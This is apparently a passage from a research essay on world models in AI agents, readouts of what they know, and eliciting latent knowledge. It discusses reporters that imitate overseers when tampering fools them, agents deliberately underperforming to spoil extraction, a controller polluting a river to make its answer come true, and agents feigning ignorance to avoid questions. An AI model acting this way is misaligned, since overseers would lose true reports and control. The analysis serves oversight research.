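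Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider agents that are competent only where their actions have the intended effects. A robot can pick up a block when its gripper is next to the block, but not from across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that if an agent plans well over long sequences of actions that work, its policy encodes an accurate model of those actions in those situations. This partial model includes the side effects of successful actions if the state description includes them. It doesn't have to cover what would happen if the agent tried an action where it doesn't work, which overseers may well want to know before they deploy the agent somewhere new.

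An agent may also plan better with the partial model. In a simulated task with three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of a robot's moves. A search over all moves found no reward within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the moves that seemed feasible, the search found a reward in 2.75 simulations on average.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and instead requires low average regret, where regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. In the results for partly hidden environments, the agent bets on whether a given result will follow a sequence of actions. If the result has probability 0.9, betting against it gives up 89% of the best achievable chance of winning. If the probability is 0.51,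 the wrong bet gives up only 4%. An agent with low regret therefore gets most of the lopsided bets right, but it could still get many of the close ones wrong.

Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem applies this to memory. Suppose pollution is permanent, as before, and the tank is full. If the controller has never pumped, the river is certainly clean. If it has pumped ten times, the chance that the river is clean is 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The controller has to bet on whether a water sample will be clean. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, and its regret averages at least 48%. So a controller with low regret on these bets must remember something about how often it has pumped.

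Nayebi writes that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The theorem also comes close to assuming what an overseer would want it to prove, because an agent that reliably wins bets about the river is in effect already answering questions about it.

### Causes and counterfactuals

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in their environment. As Richens and colleagues summarize it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. This takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in an unchanging environment. Suppose foam and dead fish always appear in the river together. As long as nothing changes, an agent can predict both perfectly and reach any goal without knowing whether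 the foam kills the fish or the dead fish produce the foam. But if someone starts skimming off the foam, the agent needs to know whether that will save the fish.

Questions about what would have happened are harder still. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities don't in general determine the answers. The proof uses a coin toss, but two computer servers also illustrate the point. A job fails half the time on either server. In one world, the failures come from bad data, so a job that fails on the first server would also have failed on the second. In another, exactly one server is faulty at any moment, so the job would have succeeded on the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so an agent could make the best possible choice every time and still not know whether a particular failed job would have succeeded on the other server.

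Overseers ask this sort of question whenever they investigate an accident. An agent that has only the transition probabilities cannot calculate the answer. It would also have to learn how the two servers' failures are related. In an environment without chance, the transition probabilities are enough, because the state and the action together determine what happens.

### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation to the transition probabilities with limited error. They show that an outsider can calculate one from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent, which is a weaker result than finding a model inside the agent. An enormous table that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although a transition probability such as 0.3 might appear nowhere in it. They accept that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses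 the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models*, and "need" is arguably a better verb than "contain", since the theorem is about what information competence requires, not where the agent keeps it.

The extraction method also has to start with a list of the states and actions, and it uses that list to set every goal. If the list leaves out the river, the recovered model will too. So an overseer who has never thought about the river can't discover the pollution this way.

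Extraction also requires giving the agent many goals. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, an efficient search for the switching point takes about six goals for each probability, or 12,000 in total. Each choice gives one bit of information. One optimal policy for one reward in an environment of this size carries only about 46 bits, and the rest of the information comes from changing the goal repeatedly. The estimates could also be wrong if the agent did badly on purpose, because that would violate the theorem's assumption about competence.

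A sufficiently competent agent is therefore not missing the answers to one-step prediction questions about variables in its goals, except for rare events. The theorem doesn't establish whether those answers are stored or derivable. It also describes a calculation by an outsider, who sets the agent thousands of goals and analyses its choices. The agent may have no way to do this itself.

### How both kinds of theorem can be true

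The proofs that an agent can ignore the river are consistent with the proofs that a competent agent must model it, because they are about different goals. The tank controller's reward depends only on the tank level, whereas Richens and colleagues' agent has to be able to pursue goals about every state, including a full tank beside a polluted river.

An agent might have many long goals that are all about the tank, such as letting it run dry exactly twice, or choosing between filling it at once and filling it later. This agent needs an accurate model of the tank, and the theorem guarantees one if full and empty count as the only two states. But the agent can still ignore the river, because the model-irrelevance condition applies to any set of goals once the facts they mention replace reward. The agent needs to model the river only if a goal mentions it or a causal link like the inspector connects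 it to the tank, no matter how many tank goals the agent has or how long they are.

The reply to the objection is therefore strongest where a side effect of one job is the goal of another. A general assistant that sometimes fills tanks and sometimes protects rivers has to know how pumping affects a river, and it still has that knowledge when it fills a tank. An agent that has done a thousand varied jobs, all on tanks, may not know this.

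Even the general assistant may not know what it has done to a particular river. It needs the pollution rule to do well when its goal is to protect rivers, but it doesn't need to count its pumpings during a job where it knows from the start that only the tank matters. The no-aliasing theorem requires something like a count only because the agent has to form its memory before it knows which bet is coming. An agent that learns its goal first can get by with remembering only what that goal requires. If an overseer later asks about the river, the agent can say how likely a single pumping is to pollute it, but without a count it can't say how likely the river is to be polluted now.

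## The computation between a model and an answer

An agent can have a complete and accurate model and still not know what follows from it. For example, the rules of chess, which fill only a few pages, determine whether the player to move in a given position can force checkmate. But a player who knows the rules and sees the board still has to work out the answer, and that can take longer than any game allows.

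Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, use chess to distinguish the effort of representing a situation from the effort of reasoning about it. A position contains about 133 bits of information, and a competent player can grasp all of it. Whether there is a forced checkmate is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains only one bit. The player may even know minimax, a procedure that is certain to find the answer. It tries every move, every reply to it and so on, assuming that each side plays its best move.

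If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining 30^10, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. A computer that checks a billion a second would take about a week. Looking 20 turns ahead would take it about 11 trillion years. Good programs skip lines that can't affect the result, but the work still multiplies with each extra turn.

The free-readout argument has this problem even when the overseer asks about something that matters to the agent. A good agent may never work out an answer that is relevant to its decision, because doing so takes too much computation for what it adds. In chess, for example, a forced checkmate affects which move is best. But people and programs play well by using rules of thumb, such as counting the pieces each side has left, and they win many games without knowing whether their position was winning.

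### Logical omniscience

Philosophers have a standard way to model knowledge, which ignores this cost. An agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that anyone who uses such models must accept a principle called K:

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

In these models, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth. So an agent that knows the rules of chess and the position knows whether there is a forced checkmate. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

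On this account, an agent already believes every answer that its model implies, so it would be misreporting its beliefs if it replied "I don't know" to a question about a forced checkmate. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty has the same consequence, because they assume that agents make the best possible use of their models. But as Hoek (2022) points out in *Questions in Action*, an agent whose choices already reflected everything its beliefs imply would gain nothing by thinking before it acted.

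*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. Explicit beliefs are those the agent actually holds, and implicit beliefs are everything that would have to be true if the explicit ones were. Levesque restricted principle K to implicit belief by replacing possible worlds with "situations", which can leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation. An agent can then explicitly believe p, and that p implies q, without explicitly believing q. It still explicitly believes some consequences of its explicit beliefs. For example, if it explicitly believes that the tank is full and the river is polluted, it explicitly believes each half.

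An agent that has never worked out whether there is a forced checkmate has at most an implicit belief about it, so it can honestly say that it doesn't know. If honesty concerns only explicit beliefs, an overseer who wants the answer must also get the agent to work it out. But implicit belief is a very broad category, which includes both the chance that the river is still clean after five pumpings, which takes a few multiplications to calculate, and the result of perfect play from the first move of a chess game.

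### Access and questions

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that what an agent knows depends on what it needs the information for. In the 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. They contained the same information as ordinary phone books, but hackers could use them to quickly look up who had a given number. Finding a number among 100,000 entries takes about 17 comparisons if the entries are sorted by number, but an average of 50,000 if they are sorted by name.

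Human memory works in a similar way. Elga and Rayo describe a man named Jack, who can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H if someone mentions her name, but can't remember who lives in 23-H. Most people also struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo represent an agent with this kind of memory using an access table, which lists the situations in which the agent might need information and what it can retrieve immediately in each.

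If an AI agent is like Jack, it may honestly fail to answer a question that it might answer if an overseer asked it another way. An agent can also answer immediately without having stored the answer. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy with book buyers, who care only that a book ships quickly, whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. So even if a probe finds no stored answer in a network, the agent might still give one quickly.

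Seth Yalcin's 2018 account ties beliefs to questions more directly. On this account, a question divides the possibilities into groups, and a belief is a choice among those groups. Mandelkern's lecture handout *Mind & Language* (2026) presents the account with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. An absent-minded detective believes that the butler committed the crime and has overlooked the chauffeur. Does he believe that the chauffeur didn't do it? On Yalcin's account, he has settled whether the butler did it, but not whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or someone else, and thinking about the chauffeur might change his mind about the butler.

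The detective could answer at once that the chauffeur is innocent, since that follows from the butler's guilt if there was only one culprit. His answer would be sincere but of little use, because he would not have considered the chauffeur. An agent that has decided its plan is safe could answer a question about a river in the same way. On Yalcin's account, the agent has no belief about a question it has never considered, so to answer honestly it must reconsider with the new possibility in mind. Asking the question can therefore change what the agent believes, which may be what the overseer wants.

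According to Hoek, a question addresses a choice if each possible answer fixes the value of every option. Someone choosing a wine to bring to dinner has to ask what the host is serving, because the value of each wine depends on that. Hoek proposes that beliefs are answers to the questions that choices raise. If so, the tank controller has no reason to form a belief about the river.

Neither account explains chess very well. In *SSPP 2025*, Murillo Vargas argues that questions make thinking easier because they narrow what the mind has to process. But whether a player can force checkmate is a yes-or-no question, and answering it still takes a lot of computation. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about accounts that divide the mind into compartments. A bad chess player who makes the wrong move may have considered the rules and the position together, so the mistake doesn't come from storing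 them in separate compartments. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo allow "obvious" consequences to become available as an agent's attention shifts. But each step of a minimax search is obvious, and the search is slow because there are so many steps.

Kipper and colleagues suggest that an agent believes something if it is disposed to use an algorithm that lets it act on the information in time. They also object that question-based accounts attribute some beliefs too readily. Someone who knows that his debit card's security code is 107 has answered the question of what the code is. "It is prime" is a partial answer to the same question, so these accounts imply that he also believes the code is prime. On Kipper and colleagues' account, he believes this only if he can work it out fast enough. To do so, he has to try dividing 107 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which takes a few seconds.

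This account fits oversight best because it makes the time limit explicit. An agent that honestly says "I don't know" after one second may be able to answer after an hour. The overseer needs more information than "I don't know" provides, so an agent that has the relevant facts could add that it hasn't done the calculation and estimate how long that would take.

### How hard inference can be

Agents that reason with probabilities face the same difficulty as chess players. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which uncertain variables influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

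Suppose a factory has 50 valves, each equally likely to be open or shut. It also has 200 seals between its waste and the river. Each seal depends on three of the valves and fails if at least one of them is in the wrong position for that seal. The waste reaches the river only if every seal fails. The model fits into a few hundred small tables, but the obvious way to calculate the chance of a leak is to go through all 2^50 combinations of valve positions, about a million billion.

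Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. In the factory, even finding out whether a leak is possible is a version of the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Cooper's result concerns the worst case. Many networks are much easier, for instance if the diagram contains no loops and each variable depends on only a few others. An agent can also estimate the chance of a leak by trying 10,000 random combinations, which gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point. That is accurate enough for common events. But if one combination in a million produces a leak, there is a 99% chance that the sample will contain no leaks.

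An overseer may also be unable to check the answer. If the agent reports a combination that leaks, the overseer can confirm it by going through the 200 seals, but there may be no short proof that no combination leaks. In problems like this one, it is harder to verify that a plan is safe, which is the answer overseers usually hope for.

### Choosing which answers to make cheap

An agent can do some of the computation in advance. Chess programs, for example, can look up a result almost instantly in endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. But the tables for up to seven pieces take up more than ten terabytes, while the rules of chess take up a few pages.

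Computer scientists call this kind of preparation knowledge compilation. A program translates a set of facts, once, into a form that makes certain later questions quick to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares such forms by how compact they are, which questions they make fast to answer, and which changes to the facts they make fast to carry out. The initial computation is worthwhile if enough questions follow. *The Language of Search* (2011) gives the example of ordered binary decision diagrams, which represent logical rules as branching charts. Checking whether two rules always agree is hard in general, but once a program has compiled both into these charts with their variables in the same order, the check takes the same short time however large the rules are.

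Compiling a model to answer one kind of question quickly doesn't necessarily help with a similar kind. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that finding the most probable explanation of the evidence and computing the probability of a statement differ in difficulty. With a compact form called DNNF, a system can quickly find the most probable explanation, but in general it can't quickly compute a statement's probability. A repair robot that used DNNF could quickly name the most likely cause of a fault but take a very long time to tell its overseer how probable that cause was.

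Training an agent resembles compilation. Developers use a lot of computation once so that the agent can quickly answer the question of what to do next each time it comes up. If they didn't also train it to answer its overseer's questions quickly, the agent may have to work out those answers from its model, much as a hacker with a phone number and an ordinary phone book has to search the entries for the matching name.

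### Usable information

Classical information theory can't express the difference between the two phone books, because it measures how much one thing reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. By this measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, even for someone who can't break the code.

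Their alternative depends on who is reading. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. The information about Y that this reader can get from X is

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve without seeing X, and H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest that any can achieve after seeing X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true answer. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the measure equals classical mutual information.

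In a simple example, an agent can press a button that opens a gate if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The gate starts shut, and at each of ten steps the agent presses the button with probability one half, logging a 1 for a press and a 0 otherwise. The log contains one bit of information about whether the gate is now open, because an odd number of presses leaves it open. But a linear predictor, which can only add up weighted entries, does no better than chance, so the log has no usable information for that predictor. If the agent instead keeps one entry that it flips at each press, the same predictor can use the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this more generally: a representation that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear way can contain a lot of information about it but little that is usable.

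The same problem affects probes. A simple probe may fail to find the gate's position even when the agent has everything it needs to work it out. A more powerful probe might succeed by counting the presses itself, which would show that the agent had the information but not that it had stored the answer. Whether a probe's result counts as a readout therefore depends on how much of the computation the probe does.

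Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, and so does counting the button presses. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the classical rule that processing never creates information, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A controller that represents only the tank level therefore can't determine the river's condition through further computation.

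### Long-run consequences

Overseers often want to know the long-term effects of an agent's plan. The agent may evaluate its plans with a value function such as V*, which takes those effects into account but reduces them to one number.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. A plan that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 100. So does a plan that earns 1.1 per step for about 239 steps, then destroys the factory and earns nothing more. An agent that has only these values can't tell its overseer which plan destroys the factory. It also has little reason to find out, because the values are nearly equal.

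Discounting also removes most of the reason to look far ahead. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Losing the equivalent of 1,000 steps of full reward at that point counts the same as losing 4% of one step's full reward today. If rewards are between 0 and 1, all the rewards from that point on contribute at most 0.004% of the largest possible value. A thousand steps take less than 17 hours for an agent whose steps last a minute, and almost three years for one whose steps last a day.

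An agent with a world model can instead simulate the future one step at a time, which researchers call a rollout. The obvious difficulty is that errors accumulate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove a limit on the resulting error in the predicted total reward, without discounting. Suppose that the model gets every reward right, that rewards are between 0 and 1, and that at each step its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability is wrong by more than ε. With h steps left, the error in the total is at most

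½ h(h − 1) ε.

The limit grows with the square of h because longer rollouts have more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can affect every later step. The table shows the limit for ε = 0.001.

| Steps left | Largest possible total reward | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499.5 |

At 1,000 steps the guarantee is almost useless, even though the model is very accurate at each step. Actual errors may be much smaller than the limit, which allows for the worst case. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists reliable long-horizon prediction among the current challenges for world models.

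Some long-run questions are easy. After 100 pumpings, the river is almost certainly polluted, and an agent that put the risk per pumping at 0.2 instead of 0.3 would reach the same conclusion. It could also calculate the chance that the river is still clean, 0.8^100, without simulating anything. Long-run predictions are more reliable where a process settles into the same final state whatever happens on the way, as with many irreversible side effects.

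But a rollout simulates only the variables in the model. If the controller tracks only the tank level, a rollout of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 tank levels and nothing about the river. A model that includes the river may still be wrong about it without hurting the agent's performance, since, as Zhu and colleagues note, a large error in an irrelevant variable may not change any decision. Their method lets an agent act on its world model's predictions only if the predicted benefit exceeds a limit on the errors that affect the decision. This protects the agent's reward, but an agent that passes this test could still mislead an overseer about the river.

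### When more computation is enough

An overseer can often get an answer by having the agent do more computation. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 simulated steps to choose an action, and an overseer wants to know the chance that the river will be polluted 1,000 steps from now. If the model includes the river, 100 rollouts give an estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. They take 100,000 simulated steps, 100 times as many as the decision itself. Doing this for every decision would take a great deal of computation, but doing it for the one decision in 1,000 with the highest stakes would add only 10% to the total. The same rollouts could also answer other questions about the variables in the model.

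The reply also works if the overseer can wait. An agent that has to act within a second may have no time for rollouts, but if it has kept a record, it can run them afterwards. Running them later helps with an investigation but can't prevent an irreversible action. For such actions, the overseer has to ask before the agent acts and delay it until it answers.

More computation doesn't help much when the work multiplies as the problem grows, as in chess. A computer 30 times as fast can search only one more turn in the same time if it has to examine every line of play. For questions like these, the overseer may have to accept an estimate, or choose a plan whose consequences are easier to work out. In the factory example, the overseer could require one seal that holds in every valve position, which would rule out a leak without any search.

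Computation also doesn't help if the model is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on three sets of tasks that involved software tools. One agent, based on a small language model, succeeded 63% of the time on its own but only 51% when it always followed its world model's advice. With their method for deciding when to trust the advice, it succeeded 92% of the time.

When an agent fails, an overseer may not be able to tell whether it needed more computation or a better model. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even if the overseer knows the agent's planning procedure and world model and watches any number of its attempts. They construct a family of two-step environments that all produce the same observations. In some, the whole loss comes from poor use of the model, and in others it comes from the model's errors about actions that the agent never tries. An overseer can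 distinguish these cases by intervening, for instance by keeping the planning procedure fixed and giving the agent an accurate model. If the agent fails to answer a question, the overseer can first give it more time, to test whether it can derive the answer from its model, and then give it the facts it might lack. If it succeeds only with the new facts, its model was probably missing something, though still more time might also have been enough.

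## Whether training on questions makes agents represent the answers

The water-tank controller has no reason to track the river because its reward depends only on the tank. But if overseers regularly ask whether the river is polluted and reward correct answers, the river becomes relevant to how the controller chooses to answer. In principle, overseers could do this for any variable they care about. The objection to free readouts would then apply only to questions that nobody had trained the agent to answer.

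### What a reward for answers buys

Suppose the controller starts with a full tank and a clean river, follows its usual rule for 20 steps, and then has to say whether the river is polluted. A correct answer earns 1 point. If the controller represents only the tank level, its best strategy is always to answer "clean", which is right in 58% of runs. If it also counts how many times it has pumped, it can answer "clean" after zero or one and "polluted" after two or more, which is right in 68%. Rewarding correct answers therefore gives the controller a reason to keep a count and to learn from the overseers' feedback how often pumping pollutes, neither of which its original task required.

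No reward can get this controller above 68%, because the count doesn't determine whether the river is polluted. It would need a water sensor to do better. The incentive is also weak if questions are rare. The count adds 0.1 points per question, so if overseers ask after one run in a hundred, it adds an average of 0.001 points per run. A controller with little memory might do better without the count.

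Rewarding answers can make the side effect worse. After the controller has pumped twice, the answer "polluted" is right 51% of the time. Pumping a third time would raise this to 66%, which adds 0.15 points to the expected reward for the answer. Pumping into a full tank reduces the controller's future reward by only about 0.1 points, so if a question is due next, the controller does best to pump again and answer "polluted". Overseers can avoid this by rewarding a separate system for the answers, with no control over the pump.

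A harder problem is that overseers have to know the right answer to reward it. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for someone who can't observe it directly, and point out that developers' feedback can't depend directly on variables that are latent for them. If overseers judge the river by looking for oil on the surface, the reward depends on the oil they see, so the controller has a reason to predict how the river will look to them. That is different from knowing whether the river is polluted. Overseers could tie the reward to the pollution itself by testing the water during training, but they can't test then for consequences that will take decades to appear.

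The same limit applies to agents that have to predict or please people. Such an agent has good reason to model what people care about. It probably has some concept of a poisoned river, for example, because it needs that concept to predict how a town would react to one. But it has a reason to know whether a particular river is poisoned only if people notice the damage, for example by finding dead fish, because otherwise the damage doesn't affect their reactions or ratings.

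### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues studied how to get honest answers from an AI that knows more than the people judging its answers. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage people would like.

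Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the fake or the picture, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor, even though it never shows up in the output.

Developers could add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. They would train it only on scenes that people fully understand, such as clumsy tampering by a weak AI. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. The two give the same answers until the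 tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

One attempted fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter could still match these labels without translating the predictor's knowledge, by reasoning in human terms more thoroughly than the observers did. This reporter would miss a trick only if the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator, which is the reporter Christiano and colleagues want, would also be wrong.

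Another approach is to penalize reporters for using a lot of computation. The human simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion for every question, whereas the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences. This advantage depends on the predictor having stored the answer. If the answer still has to be derived, the direct translator must compute it too, and the penalty may favor a quick guess. Christiano and colleagues found that the method can fail even for stored answers, because searching a huge predictor for the relevant facts may take longer than reasoning like a person.

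### Inference before translation

In earlier work, Christiano expressed the two reporters as formulas. A person's world model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what someone would observe in each history. The AI's model has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. A function c translates the AI's histories into the person's. Given a question q and observations ω, the answers are:

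IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

To give the intended answer, the agent first infers from the observations how probable each history is in its own model. It then uses c to convert the result into human terms and answers the question. Only these last two steps are translation. The free-readout argument depends on the agent having already done the inference, but an agent that chose its action with a rule of thumb may not have done it.

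The formula also assumes that a suitable c exists. Christiano discusses the case where c has to throw away detail, for example because the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't. The tank controller's model instead lacks detail that the person's model has. It has one history in which the tank empties and the controller refills it, but the person's model has two, one with a clean river and one with a polluted river. A function from the controller's histories to the person's would have to pick one of these arbitrarily, so its output would be in the person's terms, but the part about the river would have no basis in the controller's model.

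### Making the honest reporter pay for itself

Training tends to favor simple solutions, and an honest reporter may be more complicated than a dishonest one. Christiano illustrated this with a world model that takes about a trillion bits to specify. An honest reporter, which translates the model's knowledge into language, takes another 10,000 bits because it has to encode what words mean. A dishonest reporter, which predicts what people would say, takes only another 1,000 bits because the world model already includes people.

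Christiano proposed using the translation to simplify the rest of the model, which would offset the bits needed to specify the translation. Training would first choose both reporters and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This step takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. Training would then fill in the rest, on the condition that both reporters agree on a set of questions that people answered correctly. Most possible models of people would fail this condition, because the people in them would use words wrongly. If only a fraction 2^−10,000 of them pass, the condition reduces the bits needed for the rest of the model by 10,000, to N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the dishonest reporter alone.

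Training doesn't ensure an honest reporter if a dishonest one scores equally well. Christiano suggested breaking the tie with examples where ordinary labelers make mistakes and a more careful process catches them, but this relied on several optimistic assumptions. He later argued that the method didn't seem to handle cases where a person's way of reasoning is simple enough for the reporter to learn from scratch.

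Both reporters use the same world model, so the proposal affects which answer the AI gives, not how much it knows. The same kind of calculation can show when training on questions is likely to add knowledge. In the tank example, a controller that knows the pollution rule and keeps a count can predict the correct answer with an average surprise of 0.80 bits, compared with 0.98 bits for one that knows only the overall frequency of pollution. If the rule and the counter together take 1,000 bits to specify, the reduction in surprise makes up for those bits after about 5,500 questions, each about a separate run. If the overseers ask only a few hundred questions, a learner that prefers simple models will leave out the rule and the counter.

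### What the impossibility theorem covers

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and reward to a causal diagram of its environment. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has the variable's value when it decides. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

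A solution has to produce an agent that is honest and "robustly capable", meaning that its policy stays optimal however the probabilities in the environment change. For instance, if the station's wind gauge jams, the agent has to stop relying on it.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are all true. Overseers who can check the answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding truth. But even a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time doesn't observe enough to meet the proof's condition. Neither does the tank controller, since one pumping leaves a 30% chance that the river is polluted. The proof also requires that the agent's decisions don't change the environment in ways that affect its reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that runs a pump.

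The impossibility theorem concerns overseers who can make mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict the labels. The engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler bugs. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say both get perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the agent that imitates the engineer if the training method doesn't favor some agents that are robustly capable in training over others. If the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent imitates the engineer.

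*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a weaker result than its title suggests. Its theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that favor the honest agent on some other basis, such as a penalty on computation or evidence from tools that decode the network's activations. It makes precise an earlier argument by Christiano and colleagues, who had already turned to penalties of this kind because behavior in training couldn't separate their two reporters.

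Neither result shows whether training on questions can make an agent represent something new, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model includes every variable and that the agent immediately has every answer it can derive.

### Guesses and admissions of ignorance

Without these assumptions, a third outcome is possible besides honest translation and imitation of the overseer. The honest reply from an agent that doesn't represent the river would be "I have not modelled that", but the agent can still give a fluent answer. If its training rewarded an answer to every question, it may have learned that "the river is clean" is usually right, and may give that answer whatever has happened. It isn't hiding a belief about the river, and it doesn't need a model of the overseer.

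Christiano and colleagues would not count this guess as a failure. To show that a training method doesn't work, they require a case where the model knows its answer is wrong. Their formal goal is only that the model never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. They also want the system to run in about the same time with the reporter as without it, which leaves little time for long derivations. These restrictions are sensible for studying dishonesty, but a system could meet them all and still mislead its overseer about the river.

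Friedl and colleagues define honesty so that an agent must give its best guess, however unsure it is. They acknowledge that someone could mean the question differently, for example to ask for probabilities or to ask whether the agent believes any particular answer. The definition would then have to change.

Overseers can encourage an agent to admit uncertainty by scoring wrong answers lower than "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the agent's score. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, an answer that is right with probability p earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A controller that counts its pumpings would then say "I don't know" after one to three pumpings and "polluted" after four or more, when it is at least 76% sure.

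For training on questions to work, the overseers have to know whether the agent's answers were right, but they don't have to know what the agent knows. On questions they can't check, the agent has to extend what it learned elsewhere, and it may do so wrongly. For example, if people label a question "unknown" whenever they are unsure themselves, the agent may learn to say "I don't know" whenever a person would be unsure, even if it knows the answer. It may also learn to sound confident whenever a person would be confident, even if it has no information.

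Even an honest "I don't know" doesn't tell the overseer whether to give the agent more time or have someone test the water. A probability doesn't either, because an agent may say 50% after a careful calculation or because it has no idea. The agent could say which would help, but if it says it hasn't modelled something, the overseer can't easily check, and the agent could use that claim to avoid awkward questions.

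### Narrow and near-term questions

Christiano and colleagues consider only what they call narrow questions, which people already understand and have clear answers. They don't require the AI to explain concepts that people lack. If people blame an illness on bad air, for example, the AI needn't teach them about viruses, and it may describe events beyond their understanding as chance. But when people look safe on camera, it must distinguish the ordinary explanation from alternatives, such as a recording or actors.

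Narrow questions are easier to translate, but the agent may still lack the answers. For example, the tank controller can't answer the narrow question "Is the river polluted?"

They also suggest a way to avoid asking directly about the distant future. A person would judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and choose which possible future version of themselves, or which other person, should make further judgments. That person would do the same, and so on. Later people in the chain would understand more, and the AI would choose actions it predicts they would approve of.

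The AI still has to make long-run predictions. Suppose a plan drains 0.1% of a town's remaining groundwater each day. Nobody would notice in the first 24 hours, but after 1,000 days only 37% would be left. Someone in the third year would object, and the AI has to predict that objection before it starts the plan. To do so, it has to track the groundwater, or at least know where the trend leads.

Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because an AI that seeks long-term influence already has to reason about resources that future copies of itself will use. An AI working for people could reason the same way about keeping them safe and their options open. This is a good reason to expect such an AI to know about power and resources, but a much weaker reason to expect it to know about a town's groundwater, and it doesn't apply to an agent with no long-term plans. For harm too gradual for people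 to recognize, such as a change in the air that slowly affects their judgment, Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to, which doesn't require the AI to predict each harm.

### Telling knowledge from imitation

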